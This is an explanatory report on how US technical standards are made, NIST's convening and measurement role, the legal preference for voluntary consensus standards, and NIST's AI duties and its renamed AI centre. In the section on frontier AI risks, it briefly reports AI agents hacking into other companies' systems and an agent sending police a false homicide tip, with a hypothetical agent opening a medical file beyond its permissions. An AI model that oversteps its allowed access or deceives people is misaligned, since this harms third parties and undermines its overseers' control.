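# Private-sector-led standards and NIST's convening role in US AI policy

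## What standards are, who writes them in the United States, and what NIST does

In the United States, private organisations write most of the technical standards that industry uses, and federal agencies generally adopt those standards instead of writing their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, coordinates the federal side of this arrangement. It also runs laboratories, provides private committees with research and first drafts, and publishes guidance that is voluntary unless another rule makes it binding. The arrangement developed for physical goods and later for computers. US policy now extends it to artificial intelligence (AI), including the most powerful models, although it is unclear whether it suits AI.

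### Standards, guidelines, regulations and checks

A technical standard is a written specification, or a related management practice, that people can use to build or check a product, a service or an organisation. Wi-Fi is a familiar example. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes Wi-Fi in *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2018) as a set of standards that define one kind of wireless network, so that devices following the same standard work together regardless of who made them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a private professional society, writes those standards. No law requires laptop makers to use them, but a laptop built without them could not connect to home Wi-Fi networks, and few people would buy it.

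In everyday speech, people also use "standard" to refer to guidelines, regulations and conformity assessment. A guideline is advice from a body with some authority on the subject. NIST has published one on securing wireless networks, for example, and a business may follow all, part or none of it. A regulation is a rule with the force of law. The Federal Communications Commission limits the power at which a Wi-Fi device may transmit, and a company that sells a device above the limit breaks the law, regardless of what IEEE's standards allow. Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets a standard. A manufacturer can test its own device and declare the result, or use an outside laboratory, auditor or certifier. The Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade association, runs an outside certification programme and licenses the logo on the box.

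One counterpart in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets out how an organisation that builds or uses AI should manage it, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how the organisation audits itself. An outside auditor can certify a company against the standard. The certificate is evidence about the company's management and only indirectly about its products. A company with well-documented processes can still release a model that behaves badly, so a buyer would be wrong to treat the certificate like the Wi-Fi logo, which certifies the product itself.

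One example of a guideline is the set of ten voluntary practices on AI incidents that NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include watching for unexpected activity while a model is being trained or tested, shutting it down and confirming containment before work resumes, and notifying the government. A regulation on the same subject would require the developer to notify the government and penalise it for failing to do so.

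Manufacturers largely follow Wi-Fi standards without outside enforcement, because a device that departs from them does not work. Developers don't have the same incentive to follow the incident practices. A developer that skips the containment check can still sell its model, and the person harmed may be a stranger whose computers the model breaks into.

### The private side and the federal side

Standards bodies are organisations whose committees write standards. Besides IEEE, they include ASTM International, which covers materials and consumer products, and dozens of narrower bodies. Engineers from the companies that make a product sit on the committees with customers, researchers and sometimes officials. A committee's standard is a voluntary consensus standard if anyone with an interest may take part, no single interest dominates, and the committee follows its own procedures, hears appeals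 and reaches general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. GAO found that most written standards in the US come from producers and users working together in private bodies. An agency can also write a standard for its own use, called a government-unique standard. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (NTTAA) and the budget office's instructions to agencies, Circular A-119, both favour voluntary consensus standards.

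The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation whose members include federal agencies, coordinates private-sector standards work in the United States. It accredits the bodies that write standards, by checking that their procedures are fair and open, but does not write standards itself. It can also approve a finished document as an American National Standard. ANSI represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national bodies, one per country, and, through one of its committees, in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In many other countries, a public or semi-public institute does this work.

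The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually called SC 42. It was set up in 2017 under JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, and it wrote ISO/IEC 42001. ANSI runs the secretariat, but the United States does not control the result, because each participating country has one vote on drafts. American influence depends on bringing good drafts and persuading other delegations, and NIST's research helps American companies do this.

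According to *U.S. Standards System*, a reference page on StandardsPortal, the NTTAA makes NIST responsible for coordinating government work on standards and conformity assessment with private work, and for moving federal, state and local agencies towards voluntary standards, but NIST has no control over what other agencies do. It chairs an interagency committee and offers advice. In 2018 GAO found that the committee had not updated its charter since 2000 and had not fully settled which agency was responsible for what. The Department of Commerce accepted six of GAO's seven recommendations and rejected the other as a risk to the private-sector-led system.

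### A measurement laboratory without regulatory power

Congress founded NIST in 1901, and until 1988 it was called the National Bureau of Standards. Its oldest work concerns standards in another sense, the units of measurement. A motorist who buys ten gallons of petrol relies on an agreed gallon and on instruments that measure it correctly. By GAO's count in 2018, NIST offered calibration for about 700 types of device and sold more than 1,200 types of reference material. To make a reference material, NIST analyses, say, a food sample until it knows the contents very precisely, then sells portions of it. A food company tests a portion on its own equipment and corrects the equipment if the reading differs from NIST's figure. The company can then print an accurate nutrition label, but NIST has no say in how much fat the food contains.

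NIST is called a non-regulatory agency because it does not license products, order recalls or fine anyone for selling a bad product. It can establish how to measure something, and companies and courts may give its findings great weight. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) draws a comparison with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes what happens to the dummies and then prescribes national safety standards. NIST also tests AI models, where developers agree to it or where anyone can download the model, but it does not then prescribe standards.

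NIST continues its laboratory work in AI through projects such as Dioptra, a software platform for testing AI systems, and a July 2026 programme that measures models on sequestered data, which is test material withheld from developers so that they cannot train on it. Like the food sample, these projects are meant to provide a common check that does not depend on the seller's word. But the safety of a model, unlike fat content, is not a settled quantity, so NIST has to help work out what to measure before anyone can measure it well.

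NIST's best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) describe it as a way to manage AI risks to individuals, organisations and society. It is a guideline that groups the work under four headings: "govern" (assign responsibility and set policy), "map" (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), "measure" (test and track the risks) and "manage" (decide which risks to treat first and what to do about them). NIST also writes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or sector, and it published one for generative AI in 2024. The framework sets no minimum level of safety. Each organisation decides how much risk it will accept, so two companies can both follow the framework in good faith and release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. This flexibility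 has made the framework easy to adopt, but a company that says it follows the AI RMF is describing its process, and an outsider needs more information to draw any conclusion about the model.

### The AI centre and its three names

NIST tests advanced models through a small centre that has changed its name twice. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to assess risks and publish safety benchmarks, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He dropped the word "safety" deliberately, complaining of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. NIST (2025) confirmed that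 the centre would stay within NIST. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters reported on its staff in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The second change was mostly in wording. In 2025 NIST described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the description with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre develops guidelines, helps industry develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their models. It also examines foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. Its job of testing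 companies' models may sometimes conflict with its job of defending the same companies against foreign regulators.

The centre has a consortium of outside organisations, which began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements when it dropped "Safety" from the group's name in May 2026. The consortium has been more visible since then, and its task group on monitoring and containing AI agents commented on the October incident practices.

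CAISSI formally remains part of NIST, but its place in government has become less clear. The Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, while NIST presents it as one of its own centres, and the head of NIST is also CAISSI's acting director. In October, Reuters, citing a report by The Information, wrote that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that White House staff had asked people at CAISSI to report to them informally.

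The "Super Intelligence" in its name comes from a White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints in full, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not alter statutes or require agencies to rewrite old regulations or contracts. This is why NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), retitled within a day of the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

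Under the order, "SI" means what "artificial intelligence" already meant in federal law, which Business Today's *AI is like fake news* summarises as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every field, but a federal document's use of "SI systems" does not imply that one exists. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, so the scope could change. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps adopted the term in October with a note that rules on security, privacy and purchasing stay the same. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, though The Straits Times'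 *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that requiring companies to use it would probably take a formal rulemaking.

### Frontier AI and the risks at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, even though it is no less capable or dangerous than before.

Two of the risks that concern governments most are that people with bad intentions will use AI models to carry out cyber attacks or to make biological or chemical weapons. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them as readily as it helps an owner repair them. A model can also give someone knowledge or practical help towards a biological or chemical weapon that they could not otherwise have made. NIST says CAISI's evaluations concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity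 and chemical weapons, and NIST's draft guideline on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, has one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse.

AI systems can also act outside their instructions with no such person involved. This worry mainly concerns agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps without a human prompting each one. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, reported in 2026 that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In another case, an agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. NIST has begun to treat such events as a distinct subject. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the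 resulting report in November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

The government's most prominent response so far is another voluntary agreement, which leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking "in unintended ways". Auditors need criteria to audit against, but Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight. An agent can pass despite making a serious mistake along the way, which only an examination of every step would reveal.

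In the United States, private committees would ordinarily write the missing standards, with NIST supplying research and drafts. NIST could in principle do more, but a law may forbid it, a policy may discourage it, or it may lack people and money. Each obstacle calls for a different remedy. Committees that work by agreement have served well where every participant gained from a common design, as the makers of Wi-Fi equipment did. With frontier AI, however, a developer may gain by leaving out a precaution, the harm may fall on people who have no seat on the committee, and the models may change before the committee finishes. It is unclear whether a system built for voluntary agreement can handle risks of that kind.

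## The legal preference for voluntary consensus standards

Section 12(d) of the U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1995), or NTTAA, which became law in March 1996, requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards the government writes for itself, wherever this is practical. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) provides instructions for carrying out this duty. The two texts create a strong preference for consensus standards but do not ban government standards. They mainly address which standards agencies use, and an agency may turn down a consensus standard because another one would be more useful.

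### The wording of section 12(d)

The NTTAA is mainly about inventions that companies make jointly with federal laboratories, but section 12(d) requires all federal agencies and departments to use technical standards that voluntary consensus standards bodies have "developed or adopted" to carry out policies the agencies themselves have chosen. The word "adopted" matters for NIST because a committee can take a draft from a government laboratory, put it through its own process, and produce a consensus standard like any other.

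Congress defined technical standards as "performance-based or design-specific technical specifications and related management systems practices". A performance-based specification for an AI agent might require it to refuse a certain share of forbidden requests and let the developer decide how. A design-specific one might prescribe a particular kind of access control. The definition also covers management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which deals with how an organisation runs its AI work. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' budgets and regulations, excludes institutional codes of ethics from the definition, so an AI company's published ethical principles do not count as a standard.

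Congress also requires agencies to consult the standards bodies. Agencies have to take part in writing standards only when this is in the public interest and fits their mission, legal authority, priorities and budget, so an agency with no engineer to spare can lawfully stay off a committee.

An exception lets an agency depart from consensus standards if using one would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", provided that the agency's head sends OMB an explanation. OMB must then summarise the year's explanations for Congress. Congress did not require the agency to get OMB's approval first, and it did not define "impractical".

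### How the policy developed

OMB's Circular A-119 favoured consensus standards before the Act was passed. By OMB's account, Congress codified that policy in the Act, added the reporting duties and authorised NIST to coordinate conformity assessment. OMB revised the Circular in 1998 to align its terms with the Act and to explain how agencies should report, according to the summary in the Department of Energy's *OMB Circular A-119*.

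Work on the current version of the Circular began in 2012. That January, OMB and two other White House offices issued a memorandum on standards work in which the government leads or convenes, a role that OMB treats as exceptional. OMB then asked the public how to change the Circular and received about 70 comments. It published a draft in 2014 and received more than 80 comments.

OMB loosened the proposed rules for standards bodies after some commenters complained about the burden. It had proposed that interested parties be able to take part at all stages, and that participants have full access to one another's views and objections. It dropped "at all stages" and asked only for enough access to resolve objections and appeals. The final text took effect on 27 January 2016. OMB committed to reviewing it within five years, but the 2016 version is still current.

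### The five attributes of a consensus process

Under the Circular, a body's process has to have five attributes before its standards qualify for the preference:

- **Openness.** Interested parties can take part without discrimination, and they can see how the process works.
- **Balance.** A broad range of parties is meaningfully involved, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- **Due process.** The body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice of meetings, allows time to study drafts and has a fair way of resolving conflicts.
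- **Appeals.** Someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- **Consensus.** The participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after considering objections fairly.

If a standard includes patented technology, the body's policy must also cover disclosure and licensing, so that a patent holder cannot wait until everyone depends on the standard and then refuse to license the technology.

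These attributes all concern procedure, so a committee can have every one of them and still publish a weak test. If developers, customers and researchers all sit on a committee for AI agents, they may agree on an easy test because it is the only one nobody objects to. A member who thinks the test is too easy cannot appeal on that ground, because the appeals process covers only procedural complaints. Balance is also hard to achieve, even when it is required. OMB warns that fees and the way committees work can keep out small companies, public interest groups and the general public, and it tells agencies to take such barriers into account.

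The agency therefore has to judge the standard's merits. OMB lists more than a dozen factors to consider, including how well the standard protects health and safety, what it costs to follow, whether the agency could enforce it and how much knowledge has advanced since the committee wrote it. Mainly empirical measurement methods ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that involve less objective judgements.

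That distinction is useful for AI. Counting how often an agent exceeds its permissions is largely a matter of measurement, and experts from rival companies might well agree on a procedure. How many violations to tolerate is a question about risk, and OMB's Circular does not restrict any power Congress has given agencies to decide what level of risk is acceptable. A regulator with authority over AI could therefore use a committee's counting method and set the limit itself.

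### When a consensus standard is impractical

Congress did not define "impractical", and OMB defined it broadly. Using a consensus standard is impractical if it would fail to serve the agency's needs, or would be infeasible, inadequate, ineffectual, inefficient or inconsistent with the agency's mission. It is also impractical if the standard would be more burdensome or less useful than another. An agency can therefore decide for itself to reject a usable consensus standard, as long as it shows that it has something better.

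The Circular creates no new right to sue an agency, so a standards body cannot sue under it when an agency decides against using its standard. The main restraint on the agency is having to explain its decision. A department whose field already has many standards committees would face extra work, a public explanation and probably an argument with the industry if it wrote its own standard, so using an existing one is easier for most purposes.

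When an agency rejects a consensus standard, OMB tells it to consider other private standards before writing its own, if they meet its needs, work well technically and economically, and are widely used in the market. Commenters had asked for this option because useful standards for emerging technologies do not always come from a traditional committee. AI agents are likely to be one such technology. NIST's initiative on agent standards, announced in early 2026, includes support for open-source protocols, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. A protocol maintained by an informal community might have thousands of users and no appeals process. It would not be a voluntary consensus standard, but an agency could still use it if no consensus standard were suitable.

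The law therefore favours consensus standards over government ones, and the Circular also allows for private standards that fall short of consensus. The Act lets an agency use standards from outside the consensus bodies when using consensus standards is impractical, but the agency must explain why. The Circular's reporting procedures cover only government-unique standards used in place of consensus ones. An agency that chose a company's specification over a consensus standard would seem to owe an explanation under the Act, but the Circular has no procedure for giving one.

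In the preamble to the Circular, OMB calls its instructions "a floor—not a ceiling" for when and how agencies should use standards. It means that agencies can add their own guidance to the Circular, not that every consensus standard is a minimum on which agencies should build. The phrase does not appear in the operative text. OMB does write elsewhere in the preamble that agencies may build on consensus standards where their obligations require it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission did so with bunk beds, issuing rules that go further than the existing ASTM standard to protect children from being trapped and killed.

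### Incorporation by reference

An agency can make a voluntary standard compulsory by incorporating it by reference, which means naming the standard in a regulation without reprinting its text. The Access Board, which sets federal rules on access for people with disabilities, has incorporated about 25 consensus standards this way, on subjects from web content to playground surfaces.

The practice creates a problem of access, because standards bodies hold copyright in their documents and many of them charge for copies. A company could find itself bound by a rule that it has to pay to read. Federal law requires that an incorporated standard be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, and the Office of the Federal Register, which approves incorporations, decides what this means. Its 2014 rules require agencies to summarise the material and explain where people can find it. OMB adds several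 things for agencies to weigh:

- whether the standards body will let people read the standard free of charge on its website while they comment on the proposed rule
- what a copy costs and whether the people affected can afford it
- how far the public needs access in order to scrutinise the agency's work
- whether the body can supply a summary that a lay reader would understand.

OMB tells agencies not to reject a standard only because one or more of these is missing, and to respect the standard's copyright. Some commenters wanted every incorporated standard to be free online, but OMB considered that question outside the Circular's scope. For an AI rule, a researcher checking whether a required test was strict enough might be able to read it only on a screen, and only during the comment period.

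Incorporated standards can also go out of date. A regulation refers to a particular edition, so when the committee revises its standard, the legal requirement stays the same until the agency amends the regulation. OMB tells agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years, or sooner if safety or technological change makes it urgent. For updates that nobody is likely to contest, agencies can use a quicker procedure called the direct final rule. According to the *Twenty-Fifth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Rioux, 2023), the federal rules on organic food still cited a 2012 edition of an ASTM method for testing how plastics break down in soil when the Department of Agriculture reported for fiscal year 2021. A nine-year-old soil test may still be good, but a test for AI agents of that age would have been written before the products existed.

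### Officials as equal members

Agencies can influence a standard before deciding whether to use it. OMB advises officials to take part in standards committees on an equal basis with other members, which includes debating, voting and serving as chair if the members choose them. An agency can also pay membership fees, give grants, host meetings and help test a draft. Congress exempted standards work from a rule against paying employees' membership and conference fees. The Justice Department advised in 1998 that officials may sit on the boards of standards bodies without breaching conflict-of-interest law if those boards play an integral part in setting standards.

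Because officials participate as equals, they should avoid even the appearance of undue influence, and a committee can outvote them. But their participation does not commit their agency to the result. An official from a regulator may argue for a stricter test and lose the vote, but the agency keeps all its legal powers, including the power to find the committee's standard inadequate. Other members know this, which gives a regulator some influence over the committee. NIST has less bargaining power because it is not a regulator.

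Some agencies put much effort into committee work. In fiscal year 2024, Consumer Product Safety Commission staff helped with voluntary standards for 88 products, product areas or hazards. On AI, the Department of Commerce reports that in fiscal year 2025 NIST prepared detailed comments on 18 drafts and project proposals for the American group that advises on SC 42's work.

### An agency that needs to test AI agents

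Suppose a federal agency wants to buy an AI agent to book staff travel. It needs a test of whether the agent stays within its permissions, and the agency's legal options depend on what standards bodies have produced.

If a committee has already published a suitable test, the agency must use that test rather than its own. It cites the standard when it invites bids, and it has nothing to report. The agency still decides whether it wants an AI booking agent at all and what result is good enough. For example, if the standard describes how to run a thousand bookings and count the unauthorised actions, the agency can accept one such action or insist on none. It can also let a bidder offer results from a different test that the agency finds equally suitable.

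The published test might instead be inadequate because, like older agent tests, it checks only the final booking and would pass an agent that opened an employee's medical file along the way. The agency can reject this test as impractical because it doesn't meet the agency's needs. It might keep the booking exercise and add a check of every step, since the Circular allows agencies to use part of a standard. It might also choose a better test that developers already use widely, even if no consensus body has approved it, or write its own. If it writes its own, it would ordinarily have to identify the test as government-unique in the invitation to bid, let bidders suggest consensus alternatives, and explain in its annual report why it rejected any of them. The Circular drops these steps for commercial off-the-shelf products, so an agency that buys the same travel agent as other customers may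 not have to follow them.

Button batteries, which can kill children who swallow them, are a similar case. Congress had required warnings on battery packaging, and staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission compared 14 existing standards and foreign requirements with the law and found that none met it. The commission therefore wrote its own labelling rule for the packaging, a government-unique standard that borrows from several of those documents. For products that contain the batteries, a good private consensus standard existed, UL 4200A, and the commission incorporated it in the same regulation.

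If no committee has published a test for the agent, the duty to prefer consensus standards has no effect, and the agency has even more freedom. It can write a test, use a private one from outside the consensus system, ask a standards body to start work, or run its own process along the lines of the five attributes. But if a committee is already working on a standard that would probably be practical and ready in time, the Circular still advises the agency to join the committee, or at least follow its progress, rather than develop its own standard.

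For AI, it may be hard to tell an inadequate standard from a missing one. NIST is preparing a draft standard on AI testing for SC 42 to develop. According to the Department of Commerce, the draft offers a general framework for planning and carrying out tests and does not focus on specific methods. If SC 42 adopted it in that form, the resulting consensus standard would not tell the travel agency how to test a travel agent. The agency could fairly say that the standard was inadequate for its purpose, or that no standard existed for what it needed to measure. It could write its own test in either case, but the description it chose might determine whether it had to report doing so.

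### How often agencies use their own standards

Agencies report very few exceptions. In fiscal year 2024 they began using two government-unique standards in place of consensus ones and withdrew none, which left 83 in use, according to the *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025). The two new ones were the labelling rule for batteries and a set of standard test conditions from the Federal Trade Commission. Three years earlier, Rioux had counted 80 in use, with no additions or withdrawals during the year.

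Both authors, who work at NIST, conclude that the system is effective. The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they leave out the standards of the Department of Defense and NASA, which report by category through a different system. They also depend on what each agency chooses to declare, and agencies are not always careful. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's form for 2024 gives its total as zero, directly above a table that lists three. The online abstract of the 2024 report, published three months after the report itself (Reczek, 2026), mentions six new standards and 81 older ones.

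The larger omission concerns cases where no consensus standard exists. In its instructions, NIST tells agencies that they need not report a government-unique standard if there is no similar consensus standard. The Circular is less clear, because its paragraph on such cases ends with a reminder of the duty to report. If agencies follow NIST's instructions, the count of 83 measures how often they have passed over an available consensus standard, not how many standards the government has written. An agency could write a dozen AI tests for which no similar consensus standard exists without adding to the count.

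A low count can also mean that agencies had little to regulate. Few federal agencies have rules on advanced AI, so few have had to choose between a committee's AI standard and their own.

### Whether these texts forbid NIST to write standards

NIST's web page *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents* gives some support to the broad reading of the law. It summarizes the Act as directing agencies to adopt consensus standards wherever possible, "avoiding development of unique government standards". On that summary, NIST itself would seem to be in breach of the Act most of the time, because its work consists largely of developing technical documents.

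However, the phrase is not in the Act. Congress regulated which standards agencies "use", and the exception allows them to use some of their own, so it would make little sense if they could not write any. OMB explicitly says that an agency may develop a standard where no suitable consensus standard exists. Neither text has a special prohibition on NIST developing standards. Their provisions on NIST concern coordinating and advising other agencies and collecting their reports.

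Much of what NIST publishes is not a government-unique standard, which OMB defines as a standard that the government develops for its own use in regulations, purchases and other programmes. A guideline that NIST writes for private AI developers has a different audience. The preference applies if another agency puts the guideline into a contract in place of a suitable consensus standard, and that agency must then justify the choice. The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent, reported using no government-unique standards in place of consensus ones for fiscal year 2025, although NIST writes many technical documents, including the cryptographic standards that bind federal agencies.

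The best argument for the broad reading is the Circular's advice on standards that are nearly ready. If SC 42 were about to publish a good test for AI agents, OMB's instructions would discourage NIST from developing a competing one. But this advice is policy, which OMB could change without Congress. It also depends on predicting that the committee's standard will be practical and will arrive in time. If either is doubtful, NIST has much less reason to hold back.

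Trade law prohibits federal agencies from engaging in standards work that creates unnecessary obstacles to foreign commerce, and it requires agencies that develop standards to base them on international ones where appropriate. NIST therefore could not write an AI standard designed to keep out foreign products without good reason. These rules limit the content and effects of a standard, but they do not prevent NIST from writing one.

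The NTTAA makes a NIST standard less useful once a suitable consensus standard exists, because other agencies would then need a reason to choose NIST's version. This disadvantage disappears where no committee has produced a suitable standard, as is often the case in frontier AI. NIST's authority to write a standard must come from its founding statute and the AI duties Congress has added to it, not from the NTTAA's preference for consensus standards.

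## The powers and AI duties Congress has given NIST

NIST has legal authority to write technical standards for AI, but Congress has never authorized it to make companies follow them. Its general powers come from its founding law of 1901, which Congress has amended many times. Congress added specific AI duties in 2021 and, in 2022, the power to set up AI testbeds. Congress has not passed a law establishing NIST's AI centre, which the executive branch created and could close.

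### The founding statute

The current text of NIST's founding law is in 15 U.S.C. 272, *Establishment, functions, and activities*. Congress gave its powers to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through" NIST's director. The Secretary therefore has considerable say over which subjects NIST takes up or drops, except where another law gives NIST a duty.

Three of the 13 functions Congress listed relate most directly to standards, and in all three, others can ignore NIST's view. NIST cooperates with other agencies, companies, states, foreign governments and private organisations "in establishing standard practices, codes, specifications, and voluntary consensus standards". It also has the coordinating role that the NTTAA added, and it advises government and industry on technical problems.

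A second list, of things NIST "may" do, gives it more freedom to act alone. It may "develop and test standard interfaces, communication protocols, and data structures" for computer systems, and do research to develop standards and test methods for those systems. For example, an AI agent that books travel has to exchange messages with an airline's computers. This power would seem to cover a protocol for that exchange, including how the agent proves whom it is acting for, and NIST could write it without waiting for a committee. The same statute directs NIST to emphasise privately developed standards "where possible", but only when it coordinates which standards agencies use.

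NIST is non-regulatory because neither list lets it inspect companies, demand their models, give them orders, license them or fine them. It may "certify" measuring equipment and reference materials, such as the weight a laboratory uses to check its scales, but no clause mentions certifying that a product is safe. The second list ends by allowing "other activities similar to those specified". A director might stretch that to cover a voluntary certificate for AI testing, but hardly to cover fines, because nothing on the list resembles a fine.

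Congress went further in cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and wrote explicit prohibitions. Since 2014 NIST has been responsible for supporting industry-led standards in this field, but it may not prescribe specific solutions or require companies to design technology in a particular way. Under the 2014 provisions, as codified in the U.S. Code, no federal, state or local agency may use information that companies give NIST for this work to regulate them. A power company can therefore tell NIST about a weakness without its regulator using that information against it. These prohibitions apply only to the critical infrastructure work, not to AI in general.

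### The AI duties of 2021 and 2022

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. It added a section on AI, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, to NIST's statute. In the table, "shall" marks a duty and "may" marks a power that NIST need not use.

| Task | Verb | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Advance AI frameworks, standards and guidelines; support a risk framework, technical standards and tests for bias | shall | none |
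| Support measurement research and best practices; produce datasets; support AI institutes; engage in consensus standards work; sign contracts | may | none |
| Work to develop a voluntary risk management framework, and update it periodically | shall | January 2023 |
| Participate in developing AI standards | shall | none |
| Write guidance on voluntary data sharing between industry, research centres and agencies | shall | January 2022 |
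| Develop best practices for documenting the datasets used to train AI | shall | January 2022 |
| Establish testbeds (added in 2022) | may | none |

Congress authorised $64 million for this section in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, without dividing the money among the tasks. NIST cannot spend authorised money until Congress appropriates it. The duties have no end date, so they continue even though the authorised years are over.

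Congress described the risk management framework in the most detail. The framework had to contain methods for building trustworthy AI systems, assessing them and reducing their risks, as well as case studies and common definitions of terms such as safety and robustness. It also had to incorporate voluntary consensus standards and could not require anyone to use particular products. NIST published the AI RMF just as its two-year deadline arrived. AIwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (2023) quoted the lawyer Andrew Burt, who thought the framework had a very good chance of defining the usual legal approach to AI risk.

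Congress required the framework to be voluntary, but NIST chose not to set a minimum level of safety. A voluntary framework could still have included numerical limits, such as a recommendation that developers not release an agent that exceeds its permissions in more than one test in a thousand. In 2024, a bipartisan House task force concluded that the framework sets only a "theoretical baseline" and "is not a standards document", according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*. NIST could partly answer that criticism without a new law. In April 2026, it announced another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

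NIST meets its duty to participate in standards work partly by commenting on SC 42's drafts. Congress wanted this participation to ensure that AI standards reflect the state of the technology, suit their purpose and come from processes open to everyone with a stake. The two tasks due in 2022 never became as well known as the framework. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill on a related problem, which would set up a NIST pilot programme on documenting AI models, including voluntary templates.

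The optional powers are the most relevant to frontier AI. NIST may support research and best practices on how well AI systems withstand attacks, on "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks" for safety, and on anything else its director considers critical to trustworthy AI. This gives NIST a sound legal basis for testing frontier models if their developers agree. But the law doesn't require NIST to use these powers, so their use could vary widely from one administration to the next.

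The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 added the power to set up testbeds, facilities or virtual environments for trying out AI systems and studying what makes them fail, malfunction or succumb to an attack. Congress left the sums authorised for the AI section unchanged. The Act also amended NIST's founding statute to cover work on software supply chains, cloud computing and privacy technology, and allowed NIST to use "other transactions", agreements that avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. NIST could use a testbed for work like its Dioptra platform and its tests on sequestered data, though it may not need the testbed power for them.

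The more convincing reading of these statutes is that NIST may develop AI standards itself, rather than leave them to private committees. Its founding statute already lets it develop standards for computer systems, and in the AI section Congress told it to "advance" standards and to "identify and provide" them in the risk framework. Congress mostly told NIST to "support the development of" AI standards, which suggests that others write them, but a duty to support other people's work does not take away NIST's power to do its own.

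### Tasks that a successor can cancel

Presidents and Commerce Secretaries have given NIST other AI work. NIST wrote its July 2024 generative AI profile partly to carry out an October 2023 executive order, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That ended the order's instructions to NIST, but only Congress can end NIST's duty to keep the framework up to date.

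A president can also give AI work to other agencies. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government review of advanced models before release. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that he assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop the review's classified benchmarks. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

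As of early December 2026, no statute specifically authorised NIST's AI centre. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June that the centre lacked formal authorisation from Congress, and no bill to provide it has passed since. The centre still operates lawfully, because NIST's general powers appear to cover research, voluntary testing agreements and guidelines. Congress also provided up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But an annual appropriation does not define the centre's duties or guarantee that it will exist the following year.

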